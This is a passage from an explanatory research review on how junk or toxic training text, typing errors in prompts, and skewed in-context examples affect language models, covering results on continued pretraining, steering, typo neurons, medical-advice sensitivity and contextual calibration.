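| Risk score on harmful requests (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

The science score fell steadily as the share of junk rose. The other two scores hardly changed at 20% junk but were much worse at 50%.

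Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models overall. On the science questions, the version trained on junk scored 14.9 points below the version trained on control posts. For the three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap was between 3.9 and 6.7 points. On long texts, the smallest Qwen model lost 20.2 points, slightly more than Llama, while the newest lost 0.8. On a personality test, a large difference in psychopathy scores was mostly limited to Llama, which scored 39.7 after control posts and 75.7 after junk. A Qwen model of similar size scored close to zero after both.

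Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort Llama's wrong answers by how the reasoning failed. Between 75% and 84% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers, depending on the analysis, gave no reasoning at all. Wrong answers from the models that had seen no junk also often lacked reasoning, so the junk mainly made an existing weakness more frequent.

The length of the posts was only part of the cause. The gap in science scores between junk and control was 10.0 points when the researchers selected posts by length alone, and 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone. The model never saw how popular a post was, so it must have picked up something in the wording. Popular short posts contained more anger and negative sentiment than the control posts, which Xing and colleagues treat as a possible explanation. In another version of the experiment, they used GPT-4o-mini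 to select junk by its content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims. That junk lowered the science score by 8.9 points when it made up all the posts, but not at all when it made up 80%.

How harmful the junk appears depends on the control it is compared with. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on the same amount of C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and on randomly chosen posts.

| Text used for continued pretraining | Science questions (%) | Long texts (%) |
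|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Filtered web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on filtered web pages also caused more than half of the 20-point fall in the science score, so much of the fall came from the extra training itself. The damage on long texts can be attributed more easily to the posts, but most of it also occurred with random posts. With a learning rate ten times lower, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

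Xing and colleagues then tried to undo the damage. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but got even more answers wrong. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, though some of the improvement came from the stronger model's knowledge. Further training also helped, but even after instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired model remained 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less. These amounts are small by the standards of pretraining, so the damage may not be permanent.

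### When toxic text makes correction easier

Bad text can sometimes help a model, so removing as much of it as possible is not always a developer's best policy. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from scratch on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, kept the amount of clean text the same, and trained two models for each share.

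As expected, the models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text when left uncorrected. Li and colleagues then applied several corrections, including steering and preference training. Steering finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the numbers away from toxicity as the model writes. Preference training uses ranked pairs of responses. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

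| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

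After every correction in the table, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic than the clean model. Steering also raises the loss on ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between settings with a similar loss. The clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8, while the 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2. But the advantage depends on the test. On a second set of prompts, the same two settings gave a toxicity of 13.3 for the clean model and 14.3 for the 4chan model.

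Li and colleagues explain the benefit by the way a model represents concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The result is 0 if concept i's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly opposite. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data increased. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on enough toxic text can be steered away from toxicity with less effect on everything else. Modest evidence from Olmo-1B fits this account. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations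 detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues did not test whether training on false text also makes falsehoods easier to correct. Even for toxicity, the benefit depends on the developer applying a correction. Without one, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model.

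## How do typing errors in a prompt change the answer?

Unlike pretraining noise, typing errors arrive with the user's question. The figure of more than 40% from Wang and colleagues covers other flaws as well as typing errors. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, gives a narrower count, with spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users wrote freely.

Most misspelt questions probably get the same answer as correctly spelt ones. When the answer changes, it may become wrong, respond to a request the user didn't make, or give different advice on the same facts.

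### One wrong letter, several wrong tokens

The program that splits a prompt into tokens is called the tokenizer. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a stray "e" lands in the word "young":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |

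"Young" is common enough to have its own token. If a user types "youneg" instead, the tokenizer can't match the whole word and splits it into "you" and "neg". For each token, the model then looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training. The numbers for "you" come from sentences in which people address one another, and "neg" is the start of words such as "negative" and "negotiate", so neither token has anything to do with age.

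One way to measure this damage is token-edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. In the example it is 2, because "you" replaces "young" and "neg" is extra. Deleting "young" would give a distance of 1. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared character changes with word deletions across five families of tokenizers. At 10% noise, each changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and each deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

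### Why missing words affect models more evenly than wrong letters

Tao and colleagues also tested whether different models respond to the same noise in the same way. They took 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and a thousand sentences, then either replaced characters at random or dropped whole words. For each sentence they compared the model's next-token probabilities before the damage, P, with those after it, Q. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

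JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged and about 0.69 if P and Q have no token in common. Suppose that typing errors in a film review lower the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raise that of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.4. The divergence is then about 0.06, but "positive" is still the more probable answer. Typing errors can therefore shift a model's probabilities noticeably without lowering its accuracy.

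When words were missing, the 18 models drifted from their original predictions at nearly the same rate. The standard deviation across models was 2.0% of the mean. It was 4.8% with wrong characters, and similar to that in a smaller test with keyboard slips, swapped letters and the character mix-ups typical of scanned text.

Tao and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer. Leaving out "young" removes the same word for every model, but each tokenizer splits "youneg" into pieces from its own list, so different models receive different input. The best evidence for this comes from embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Wrong characters caused a spread of 14.2% across nine embedding models, compared with 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that each shared a tokenizer. With 10% of characters wrong, a model that reads text character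 by character kept 70% of its score, while three models with ordinary tokenizers and the same final training kept 49% to 55%.

The same percentage of wrong characters and missing words can do different amounts of damage. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). The number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain the damage either. At the same token-edit distance, changes to whole words altered an embedding model's output about three times as much as changes to characters, presumably because removing a word also removes its meaning.

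Someone choosing a model can't fully rely on one model's resistance to typing errors to predict another's, especially if their tokenizers differ. But the language models in this test differed little, with a spread of only 4.8%.

### How a model recovers the word

A model can often recover the intended word from a misspelling. Earlier research that Tsuji and colleagues build on suggests that the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into a representation of a whole word, and the middle layers add information from the wider context. For "a youneg swan", the early layers combine "you" and "neg", while later ones can also use "swan" and the rest of the prompt. If the layers don't recover the word, the error remains in the numbers the model uses to predict its answer.

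To find where models repair typos, Tsuji and colleagues gave ten models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% in a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, to 93% with 9 billion and to 95% with 27 billion. Typos in less important tokens should do less harm.

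They then looked for neurons that respond to misspellings. A neuron, in this sense, is one of the many numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. A neuron might react simply because a word has arrived in pieces, so the researchers also tested correct words cut up in unusual ways, such as "y / oung". Each neuron's score was

Δ = activity on misspelt text − the larger of (activity on correct text, activity on correct text in unusual pieces)

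The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores counted as "typo neurons". All the models had many in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had many in the last layers. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite an error, more of its typo neurons lay between 20% and 40% of the way through the network than when it failed. The two larger Gemma models had more typo neurons in the early layers when they failed. So later layers also help repair errors, and strong activity in the early layers can be a sign of failure.

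If typo neurons did nothing except correct spelling, switching them off would harm only misspelt text. The results for Gemma 2 were different:

| Weights | Correct text (%) | Misspelt text (%) | Correct text, typo neurons off (%) | Misspelt text, typo neurons off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 100 | 86 | 84 | 73 |
| 9 billion | 100 | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| 27 billion | 100 | 95 | 96 | 91 |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on correct text at least as much as on misspelt text. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the results by no more than 3 points, so the typo neurons matter, but apparently for reading words in general. Tsuji and colleagues also suggest that the typo neurons help with grammar and word forms.

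Tsuji and colleagues did the same with attention heads, the separate attention calculations that each layer performs in parallel. The heads that responded most to misspellings tended to spread their attention widely over the text instead of concentrating on a few tokens. But in the largest Gemma model, accuracy on misspelt text was 67% with 22 of these heads switched off and only 33% with 22 random heads switched off, which gives little sign of a dedicated spelling corrector. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the parts that repair an error from the parts that the error disrupts.

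### How much accuracy is lost?

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of realistic typing errors. Its program, MulTypo, imitates errors made on the keyboards of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, leaves one out, or swaps two adjacent letters if different hands type them. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter word. The program does not change numbers, whether written in digits or words, because that could change the right answer.

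People judged whether the errors looked natural. Out of 15 English sentences, they accepted an average of 10 from MulTypo as natural, but fewer than 5 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was an exception, with no significant difference between the two.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from three families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. They put typing errors in the questions but not in the instructions. The next table shows the results for the nine instruction-tuned models with one error per ten words, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

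| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | about 4% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the percentage losses that larger models are more robust. That holds for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen, and it depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage of the score. The small Gemma model lost 2.4 points from a score of about 24, or about 10%, and the large one lost 2.3 points from a score of about 61, or about 4%. Researchers who claim that larger models cope better or worse with noise therefore need to say which measure they are using.

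The effect of typing errors depends on the task. With one error per ten words, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their reading comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. At seven errors per ten words, far more than in normal typing, Qwen's accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from about 40% to 27%, even though every number was intact. This is probably because a solution takes several steps, and a misunderstanding in one of them spoils the rest. Adding more demonstrations to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen but didn't reduce the loss from typing errors.

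The effect also varied by language, though not consistently. With one error per ten words, scores in Bengali fell by 17.5% for Qwen, 10.6% for Gemma and 5.9% for OLMo. In English, scores fell by 5.6% for Qwen and 3.0% for OLMo, while Gemma scored 2.0% higher than on clean text. Typing errors are unlikely to have improved Gemma's performance, so differences of about 2% are probably too small to interpret.

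In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) used real mistakes. They searched Wikipedia edit histories for pairs of words that differed by a single character, assuming that the later version corrected the earlier one. Their collection, WikiTypo, has between 3,300 and 15,000 pairs for each of six languages. They trained nine models, with 179 million to 13 billion weights, on clean examples of three tasks and then tested them on clean and noisy versions of those tasks.

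Typing errors lowered the models' scores by 2.3 to 4.3 points, averaged over tasks and languages. The loss was 4 to 6 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than one point on sorting short requests to a voice assistant. The third task, finding names in text, used simulated keyboard errors because Wikipedia's corrections rarely involve names. Model size made little difference in the one family that came in five sizes. The largest model lost 2.27 points and the smallest 2.47, while the three in between lost more than either.

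In these tests, performance usually fell most in English, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues report. To explain this, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues point to the number and kind of errors inserted into the English text and to the models' higher starting scores in English. The two groups also used different models, so it is unclear which languages are most vulnerable. Because neither group tested a model with more than 13 billion weights, the results may overstate the losses for the much larger models behind today's main chatbots.

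### Why random corruption overstates the harm

Many experiments replace letters at random because this is easy. People make a narrower range of mistakes, and the most common ones also appear in the web pages that models train on. A model can learn from those pages that "teh" means "the", but "t5e" probably never appeared in them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that grammatical mistakes harmed the models they tested less than other kinds of noise did. They think this is probably because the training text already contained many such mistakes.

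Zhao and colleagues compared random errors directly with keyboard slips and with the Wikipedia mistakes, using a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights and four languages. These are its scores on two of the five tasks:

| Task | Errors per ten words | Random errors | Wikipedia mistakes | Keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Maths problems | 4 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
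| Maths problems | 7 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 7 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

Across five tasks and three error rates, keyboard slips did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons. The gap was widest in maths, where accuracy with random errors at the highest rate was less than a third of accuracy with keyboard slips. Some of that gap could be because MulTypo leaves numbers alone, while the other methods may have changed words such as "three" or "hundred" and so changed the problem itself.

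The Wikipedia mistakes did less harm than random errors in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. One reason may be that some of these mistakes aren't typing errors. In a German example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, "hören" (hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), and in a Hindi one another word replaces "and". Such changes can alter the meaning while leaving every word correctly spelt.

The comparison suggests that random corruption exaggerates the effect of keyboard slips, especially on tasks that need several steps, but it isn't a reliable upper limit for the effect of every mistake people make. The error rates used in these tests can also exaggerate the harm, because hardly anyone misspells seven words in ten, and even the lowest rate, one word in ten, represents careless typing.

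### When the model misreads the request

A typing error can cause a model to misidentify the task, not just perform it badly. In one example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, a model had to sort requests into seven kinds. It chose the wrong kind for "I want to thear the album Suites & Sweets", in which "hear" is misspelt. In a voice assistant, this mistake would start the wrong action.

Such misreadings seem to be rare for short, familiar requests, since accuracy on this task fell by less than one point. The effect of typing errors in longer instructions is harder to judge, because Zhao and colleagues kept their instructions clean to measure the effect of errors in the questions alone.

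A typing error that produces another correct word may be the hardest to notice. On an English keyboard, "s" is next to "x", so "Shorten the text" can easily become "Shorten the test". The tokenizer processes "test" normally, and the word is spelled correctly. If the user has pasted in a school exam, even a careful human reader might follow the wrong instruction.

### Different advice for the same symptoms

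In medicine, a changed answer can matter even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model advises 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If typing errors make four of its right answers wrong and four of its wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 80%, but eight patients have received different advice.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give different medical advice when a patient's message changes but the symptoms stay the same. The study used questions from cancer patients, based on GPT-4 summaries, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It altered each message in nine ways. Some versions had typing errors or extra spaces, to imitate patients with limited English or little experience of computers. Others had a more dramatic or more hesitant tone, or changed the patient's gender. Four models,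 including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, answered the messages. Another model then classified whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

A model may give different advice when it answers the same message twice, because its choice of words is partly random. Gourabathina and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the rate of change between repeated answers to the original message. If repeated answers differed for 10% of patients and answers to the misspelt version differed for 17%, the effect of the spelling would be 7 points. These were the average effects for three of the nine alterations:

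| Alteration | Manage at home (points) | See a clinician (points) | Test or referral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Typing errors changed the advice, but less than a dramatic tone did, and they tended only weakly to reduce care. Models wrongly told patients to look after themselves 1.8 percentage points more often with typing errors, compared with 5.9 points more often with dramatic language. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, much as in the example of the 100 patients.

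The result was worse when the models had to name a disease. On 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical exam questions, typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model received a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. Putting the whole text in lower case lowered it by about as much, and so did swapping the patient's gender in cases where gender was irrelevant. Some of the loss may therefore come from something all three changes share rather than from the misspelt words.

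Doctors may also react to the way a patient writes, so these results don't show that doctors would do better. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared the two and found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when only gender or style differed. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five newer models. They tested tone and gender but not typing errors. Because rewording could have altered the medical facts, they separately analyzed cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' average accuracy changed by less than one point, while the models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points.

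The two studies of patient messages found changes in opposite directions. In the 2025 experiments, models tended to recommend less care when the messages were altered. In the 2026 experiments, the models already recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewording the messages often made this worse. Both results may be right, since the models and cases were different. A clinic could not correct for the effect by making all of a model's advice a little more cautious, because with some models that would only add to the unnecessary visits and tests.

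## What goes wrong when the user's examples are a skewed sample?

A skewed set of examples can mislead a model even when it contains no typing errors or wrong answers, as in the film-review prompt, where 14 of the 16 reviews were favourable.

### Bad luck, uneven choice and the wrong population

Suppose that half of all reviews are favourable and a user picks 16 at random. The chance of getting exactly k favourable ones is

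P(k) = C(16, k) / 2¹⁶

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews out of 16. An even split of 8 to 8 turns up in 19.6% of draws. A split of 11 to 5 or worse, in either direction, turns up in 21%, so even a careful user is slightly more likely to get a clearly lopsided prompt than a perfectly even one.

A small sample can also miss a rare category. *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of texts sorted by emotion in which "surprise" makes up 4%. About half of all random samples of 16 texts would contain no example of it.

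Chance imbalance shrinks as the sample grows. With 64 reviews instead of 16, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 5 has a probability of only about 0.4%. But a larger sample doesn't correct for uneven selection. If the user copies more reviews from a page of complaints, the sample stays skewed but seems more reliable because it is larger.

In the third case, the examples come from a different population than the question. "Terrifying" is usually a complaint in a review of a children's cartoon and praise in a review of a horror film. Even a balanced set of cartoon reviews could therefore lead a model to misread "terrifying" as a complaint in a horror review.

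Gao and colleagues separate these problems with a formula. If P_c describes the examples and P_t the cases the user wants answered, then an example with text x and label y should count in proportion to

P_t(x, y) / P_c(x, y) = [P_t(y) / P_c(y)] × [P_t(x | y) / P_c(x | y)]

The first factor corrects the mix of labels. If 14 of 16 reviews are favourable but the population is evenly divided, this factor is 0.57 for a favourable review (0.5 / 0.875) and 4 for an unfavourable one (0.5 / 0.125). The second factor corrects for differences within a label. For the balanced cartoon reviews, the first factor is 1, so all of the correction must come from the second.

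### Favouring common and recent answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in a prompt for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They counted how often it answered "positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model heavily favoured it. They call this majority label bias.

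The model also favoured verdicts near the end of the prompt, a tendency called recency bias. This could outweigh the majority verdict. After three favourable reviews followed by one unfavourable one, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "negative". With two examples, one positive and one negative, reversing their order cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, barely better than guessing.

A single demonstration is the most skewed sample possible because it shows only one answer. On a task that involved sorting texts into 14 topics, adding one demonstration lowered the model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated the demonstration's topic. The model also repeated answers from the prompt on factual questions. When the prompt contained four such questions with their answers, 50.2% of the model's own answers repeated one of those four, although a repeat was correct only 24.7%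 of the time.

A third tendency comes from pretraining rather than from the examples. GPT-3 tended to answer with words that are common in its training text. On the 14-topic task, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set had equal numbers of both. So even a balanced prompt doesn't guarantee balanced answers.

### Correcting the lean with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues noticed that these tendencies mostly shifted a model's probabilities in the same direction for every input. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability for nearly every review, but the probability was still usually higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate if it had answered "positive" only when that probability was above 68%, instead of above 50%.

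Finding that threshold normally takes labelled test data. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates it without any:

1. Keep the prompt and its demonstrations, but replace the review at the end with something meaningless, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability c(y) that the model gives to each answer y.
3. For each real review, divide the probability p(y) of each answer by c(y), and choose the answer with the highest result.

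In their example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose it then rates a real review 55% positive and 45% negative. Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". In practice they averaged the probabilities from three meaningless inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a token that stands for a hidden word.

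With four demonstrations, calibration raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The full-sized GPT-3 was already at 93.6% and rose only to 94.3%. But the full-sized model improved much more at sorting news stories into four topics, from 61.0% to 85.9%.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes a model given no information should find every answer equally likely. That assumption is wrong if 80% of the reviews a user wants to sort are favourable. Someone who knows the true share of each answer can correct for this by multiplying each score by that share. In the example, the score for "positive" becomes 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71 and the score for "negative" becomes 0.2 × 1.18 = 0.24, so the answer changes back to "positive".

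A correction measured for one prompt may also be wrong for the next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for systems that choose new demonstrations for every question. *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes another method, batch calibration, which bases the correction on the model's average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of its prediction for an empty question. This correction can also be wrong if the batch is skewed.

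### Newer models lean less, but they still lean

Gao and colleagues had several models sort texts using demonstrations from lopsided collections. They describe each collection by its imbalance ratio, the size of its largest category divided by the size of its smallest. The test questions were evenly divided among the categories. These are the average accuracies on two tasks, sorting news stories and sorting questions by topic:

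| Model | Ratio 1 (%) | Ratio 10 (%) | Ratio 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights | 68.7 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 78.9 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 86.5 | 83.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.9 | 80.0 | 75.0 |

Every model lost accuracy, from about 6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 14 for OPT, the oldest model. On the news task, OPT's losses were mainly in the rare categories. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 8 to 16 didn't reduce OPT's loss, as one would expect if the cause was skewed selection rather than chance. A skewed collection also has fewer good examples of its rare categories, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell when the researchers kept the number of rare examples fixed and added more common ones.

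Models that process images have the same weakness. *BiasICL* (2025) found that the share of medical images that models classified as positive rose nearly linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested a family of language models with four example film reviews in the prompt and found that the larger and instruction-tuned models followed the majority label among the examples less.

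The effect of order also looks milder than it did in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, shuffled the prompt examples for 15 models, including GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would typically put the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart. Using entirely different examples raised the standard deviation only slightly, to 2.3 points. These figures measure only changes in accuracy, so the models may still favour the last answer.

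Recency can still matter a great deal in small models when nearly all the labels agree. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) asked six models without instruction tuning, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, to name an animal from descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced demonstrations. One correct "dog" demonstration in the last position raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration in the first position had no effect. Liu doesn't make clear whether every description labelled "cat" was of a cat, so wrong labels may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

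Models also became worse at recognising a category when the demonstrations left it out. With four animals to choose from and no "dog" among the demonstrations, three models recognised between 1% and 46% of the dogs, down from at least 78% with balanced demonstrations. Contextual calibration only partly corrected the effect of one-sided prompts. Liu tried it on one model, where it raised accuracy on the cat-and-dog task from 0% to 60%.

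Examples in a prompt can also strengthen a bias the model already has. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o judged from conversations whether students were "sensing" or "intuitive" learners. With labelled examples in the prompt, it identified 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones, so it got slightly fewer right than it would have by always answering "sensing".

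None of these experiments tested the strongest current models. The trend in the Llama and Salamandra results suggests that skewed examples would affect the strongest models less, but the losses of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash give no reason to think that size alone removes the problem.

### When a lopsided prompt helps

Balancing the labels is not always the right remedy. Many systems search a collection for the examples most similar to each new question. If the task is to classify a sports story, most of those examples will be sports stories, and a model that follows the majority label will be right.

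When Gao and colleagues tried to remove that kind of imbalance by taking the same number of demonstrations from every category, accuracy with the most lopsided collections fell further, from 45.1% to 42.5%. Contextual calibration had mixed effects on the news task. It raised accuracy from 64.0% to 74.4% when the collection had an imbalance ratio of 100, but lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 78.4% when the collection was balanced.

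Gao and colleagues' own method still searches for similar examples but adjusts each category's chance of selection, using a small balanced set to find the best adjustments. It reached 75.3% with a ratio of 100 and lost almost nothing on the balanced collection. They attribute this to correcting the second factor in their formula as well as the first. But the method learns just one number per category, tuned for accuracy, so its success doesn't show that differences within categories were the cause.

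In-context learning can even handle imbalanced labels better than ordinary training. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) compared the two on small and medium-sized models. High imbalance lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by up to 15%, and in-context learning did better whenever the imbalance was medium or high, plausibly because a model with examples in its prompt still has everything it learned in pretraining.

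### Examples from a different population

To study population shift precisely, researchers often use numbers instead of language. They train a small model from scratch on prompts made of number pairs, x and f(x), with a new rule f for each prompt. The model must infer the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new x. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces this set-up to Garg and colleagues.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, used rules of the form

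y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

sometimes with random error added to y. In training, each x was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. In testing, they moved the centre to 2 for a mild shift and to 4 for a severe one, which put the inputs typically about two and four times as far from zero as in training. The rules themselves came from the same distribution as before. Without random error, least squares, the standard method for fitting such a rule, recovers it from ten pairs wherever the inputs lie. The models got gradually worse under the mild shift and failed under the severe one. They had learned a method that resembled least squares only for the kind of input they had trained on.

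This is only indirect evidence about cartoon and horror reviews. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the examples and the question together, which changed their distance from the training data, but the examples in each prompt still represented the question. A direct test would keep the question fixed and change where the examples come from.

Other work in the same setting found better results on rare inputs. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) proves that a simple model can learn to answer questions about a rare kind of input almost perfectly, although training takes longer. *IM-Context* (2024) found that using a few examples close to the question reduced the bias when predicting numbers from lopsided data. Both results concern inputs that are rare but present in the data. If nobody has supplied a horror review, there is no nearby example to choose.

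### A model's mistake, or a reasonable conclusion from bad evidence?

Favouring the common answer can be sound reasoning, even when it leads to errors. An ideal reasoner that sees 14 favourable reviews and 2 unfavourable ones, and treats them as a random sample, would put the odds that the next review is favourable at roughly 7 to 1 before reading it. If that review's wording is three times as likely in an unfavourable review as in a favourable one, the odds fall to 7 to 3, or a 70% chance that the review is favourable. With even starting odds, the same wording would give only a 25% chance. If the sample was skewed, the reasoner will often be wrong because it started from the wrong odds.

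Recency bias is harder to justify. If the examples are independent draws, their order carries no information, so an ideal reasoner would give the same answer whatever the order. A model can also favour the most common label more strongly than the evidence supports. If all eight examples are labelled "cat", that might justify odds of about 9 to 1 that the next one is also a cat, but the description "barks, fetches sticks" should easily outweigh those odds.

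Even here, the model may have reasonably concluded that the task is to answer "cat" every time. Liu rejects explanations of this kind. In one Llama model, the middle layers favoured the right animal but the last layers overrode it, and Liu argues that an ideal reasoner would not work out the right answer and then discard it. This argument isn't decisive, because a reasoner who had inferred an "always cat" rule might also recognise the dog before applying the rule.

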